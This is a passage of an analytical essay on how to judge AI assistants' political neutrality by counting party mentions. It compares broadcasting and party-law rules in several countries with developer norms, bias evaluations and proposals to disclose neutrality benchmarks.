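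Asking the question again helps with the random assistant but never with the other one. Even with the random assistant, a user who asks five times has a 59% chance of never reading about Party D, and it takes 22 questions to bring that chance below 10%.

Neutrality could also be judged across all the answers one user sees, a level between the single answer and the total. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two policies. Under *uniform neutrality*, the system answers in the same way whoever is asking. Under *reflective neutrality*, it mirrors each user's leanings, which gives users more of what they want but may reinforce their biases. If a reflectively neutral assistant told each voter only about the party they already supported, and everyone asked equally often, each party's share of total mentions would equal its share of support.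 An audit of the totals would find no skew, even though no voter would ever hear about an alternative.

Fisher and colleagues also consider neutrality across a country's assistants, which might be neutral as a group if they leaned in different directions, as people once hoped of a varied press. They note that this has not happened, because most current models lean the same way. Such neutrality would also require users to know how each assistant leans and to consult more than one.

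The right level at which to judge neutrality depends on the concern. For the result of an election, totals matter most, because opposite skews can cancel out. But balanced totals don't help a voter who makes a poor choice after reading about only one party. Giving every party its exact share in every answer is impractical, since an account of housing policy that did this for seven parties would be tedious to read. One workable approach is to require any answer that lists the candidates to include all of them, and to measure shares of attention across many answers to questions that name no party or candidate. These shares also need to be checked for individual users, because personalised answers could be balanced in total while each user sees a skewed set.

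### Rules from broadcasting and party law

Legislators and regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in broadcasting, and have reached different compromises.

British broadcasters must give "due weight" to parties and independent candidates during an election period. The regulator Ofcom's code tells them to take account of past or current electoral support, or both, and to consider appropriate coverage for parties and independents with significant views and perspectives. The second requirement could help a party with little electoral support, such as one that wants to abolish the army. Ofcom sets no quota of minutes, but once nominations have closed, a report on a particular constituency must list every candidate standing there.

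In French presidential elections, broadcasters must treat candidates equitably before the official campaign, which means taking account of earlier results, polls and how actively each candidate is campaigning. During the official campaign, which starts about two weeks before the first round, they must give all candidates equal time. The 2022 election had 12 candidates, so Emmanuel Macron and the Trotskyist Nathalie Arthaud were each entitled to 8.3% of the time. Macron then won 28% of the first-round vote and Arthaud 0.6%. The regulator, Arcom, counts the time in which candidates and their supporters speak, as well as a wider measure of airtime that includes reports about a candidate unless they are explicitly unfavourable. Broadcasters therefore can't fill a candidate's quota with attacks.

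Under the American equal-time rule, a station that lets one candidate use its airwaves must offer equal opportunities to the other legally qualified candidates for the same office. A broadcast counts as a use only if it includes the candidate's own voice or picture, and in 1959 Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. A presenter can therefore name one candidate a hundred times and the other never without triggering the rule.

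Germany's party law sets out a principle called *graduated equality*. When a public body provides parties with facilities or services, it should treat them equally but may vary the amount according to their importance, which depends especially on earlier election results. A party with a parliamentary group must get at least half as much as any other party. Courts have applied the principle to free election broadcasts. In a 1974 case about sites for election posters, the Federal Administrative Court accepted a ratio of about four or five to one between the largest party and the smallest.

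These limits make it possible to calculate a benchmark. Suppose that Parties A to E have parliamentary groups, so that each must get at least half of Party A's amount, and that F and G must get at least a fifth of it:

| Party | Equal shares | Vote shares | Graduated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.3% | 34% | 26.9% |
| B | 14.3% | 28% | 22.1% |
| C | 14.3% | 12% | 13.4% |
| D | 14.3% | 10% | 13.4% |
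| E | 14.3% | 8% | 13.4% |
| F | 14.3% | 5% | 5.4% |
| G | 14.3% | 3% | 5.4% |

The German compromise's graduated shares are 13.0 points from the vote shares and 20.4 from equal shares. These distances add up to 33.4, the lowest total possible, so by this measure no allocation could be closer to one without being further from the other. A new party with no past votes would get the same amount as Party G, which is more than zero but far too little for a party polling at 18%.

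Not all of this applies to assistants. Broadcasting rules are designed for channels with scarce airtime, where every viewer sees the same programme. An assistant has no such limit on airtime, and its users choose the subject. Someone who asks only about Party B should get an answer about Party B, so a quota that covered every answer would penalise relevant answers. The American rule doesn't apply because candidates don't appear in person in an assistant's answers. The nearest equivalent would be to let every candidate supply a short statement, as official voter guides in some US states do.

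Ofcom's list of everyone standing is easy to apply to assistants, which can take the names from the official register. Its combination of past and current support is also easy to apply, and gives a new party some credit without ignoring the last election. The German minimum would keep small parties from being left out, and the French exclusion of hostile reports would keep a scandal from counting as generous treatment. Stricter rules near polling day would also make sense for assistants, because voters then have the least time to discover an omission.

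Enforcement is the hardest part to copy. A regulator can record a television channel and count the minutes, but conversations with an assistant are private and differ from user to user, so either the company has to count mentions in its own logs or outsiders have to send test questions. American law adds another obstacle. Fisher and colleagues warn that government restrictions on how companies moderate speech may violate the First Amendment, and cite recent Supreme Court rulings that treat moderation decisions as protected speech.

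### What developers and regulators ask for

Developers have set their own norms, mostly about viewpoints. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI counts selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as possible forms of steering, and considers refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". On topics with several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant ones and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

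That standard combines two benchmarks, acceptance and evidential support. A view can be popular but poorly supported by evidence, or the reverse. For parties, acceptance could mean votes or polls, but evidential support has no clear meaning, since evidence can support a claim about rents but not a party. OpenAI's own example is closer to equal shares than to popularity. Its model answer on whether to tax the wealthy more gives 54 words to the arguments in favour and 64 to those against, although polls usually find that most Americans are in favour.

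OpenAI says that the assistant should by default not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. This passage fits mentions better and is close to the standard of relevance. A reader who thinks three parties are standing would understand the election differently after learning that there are seven. However, the word "deliberately" weakens the test, because most omissions are probably unintentional and come from training text and web sources.

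On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition that reorganises the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model treats opposing political perspectives alike. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair written from opposing perspectives. A grader model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Among the models of late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, and Llama 4 scored 66%. Even people found it hard to judge whether two answers were alike. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed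 with one another only 85% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude and GPT-5.

Like other paired prompts, these can't show whom a model would mention unasked. The test also has an implicit benchmark, because Anthropic gave every pair equal weight, so a minor controversy counted as much as a central one. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal evaluation might weight topics by public opinion or some other measure of salience.

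Google has long favoured a third approach, which is to stay silent. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on research in this field, cites reports that Gemini was far more reticent about political figures and elections than other models. An assistant that names nobody treats parties equally in form, since each gets zero mentions, but it leaves voters with the names they already know, which helps established parties.

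An assistant can also treat parties as formally equal and still have a political lean. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test in which researchers asked seven chatbots to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly all gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. When the mainstream chatbots answered the other quiz questions, they mostly leaned left.

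Governments have so far asked for neutrality without defining it in terms of mentions. In the United States, an executive order limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", but it sets no rule for how often an assistant should name a party. Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias very broadly, and that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines.

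The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on elections and public debate, and to undergo independent audits. Damião and colleagues say that the Act clearly covers language models. The case is strongest for AI answers built into a large search engine, because the Act dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and regulates services by categories that predate chatbots. According to *LLM Civic Discourse*, an alliance of NGOs and media companies has argued to European regulators that Google's AI answers violate the Act. But the Act sets no benchmark for mentions, so each company can choose its own when it assesses the risk.

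### Disclosing a benchmark

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible and that developers should aim for approximations. Their philosophical reasons are that moderate views are also a political position and that doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is stronger. They add that nobody can verify neutrality of intent, because a decision-maker's motives can't be fully known, or neutrality of effect, because consequences are uncertain. Their technical reasons are that training text and human raters have biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

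OpenAI's results are consistent with this. The company wrote reference answers to show the objectivity it wanted, and even these did not get a perfect score from its grader.

For mentions, the argument proves slightly less than its conclusion suggests. A list of party names has no centre that could itself be a political position. An assistant can match one stated benchmark within the margin of error, but it can't match several conflicting benchmarks at once or show that the one it matches is the only fair one. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Fisher and colleagues quote, held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Total variation distance measures that degree, but only after someone has chosen the benchmark.

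Companies have good reason to disclose a benchmark instead of claiming to be neutral. A company might state that when users ask about an election without naming a party, its assistant mentions parties in proportion to the average of their last election result and current polls, and that it names every candidate when users ask who is standing. Each month, the company would publish how far its assistant's mentions were from that benchmark, with a margin of error. Outsiders could check such a statement, but they can't check a bare promise of neutrality.

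Fisher and colleagues suggest something similar in their *Political Nutrition Label*, which would list a system's leanings on several dimensions and their likely sources, with separate labels for different countries and languages. Separate labels are essential for mentions, because an assistant may describe American elections evenly and still omit half the parties in Portugal. Brookings wants a shared standard that outsiders can use to evaluate models, so that the public doesn't depend on developers' own tests. Anthropic has partly met this demand by publishing the prompts and grading instructions for its test.

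Disclosure has weaknesses. Few users will read a label, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. The main readers would be researchers, journalists and the parties themselves. A company could also wait to see its results and then choose the benchmark that made it look best. To prevent this, it would have to publish the benchmark before the campaign and publicly explain any later change.

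Disclosure also doesn't settle who should choose. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on a label, and any choice will favor some parties over others. Party D may reasonably object to a benchmark based on an election it fought before it was widely known. If the company also publishes the raw counts for each type of question, Party D can recalculate the skew using polls as the benchmark and make its case with the same data.
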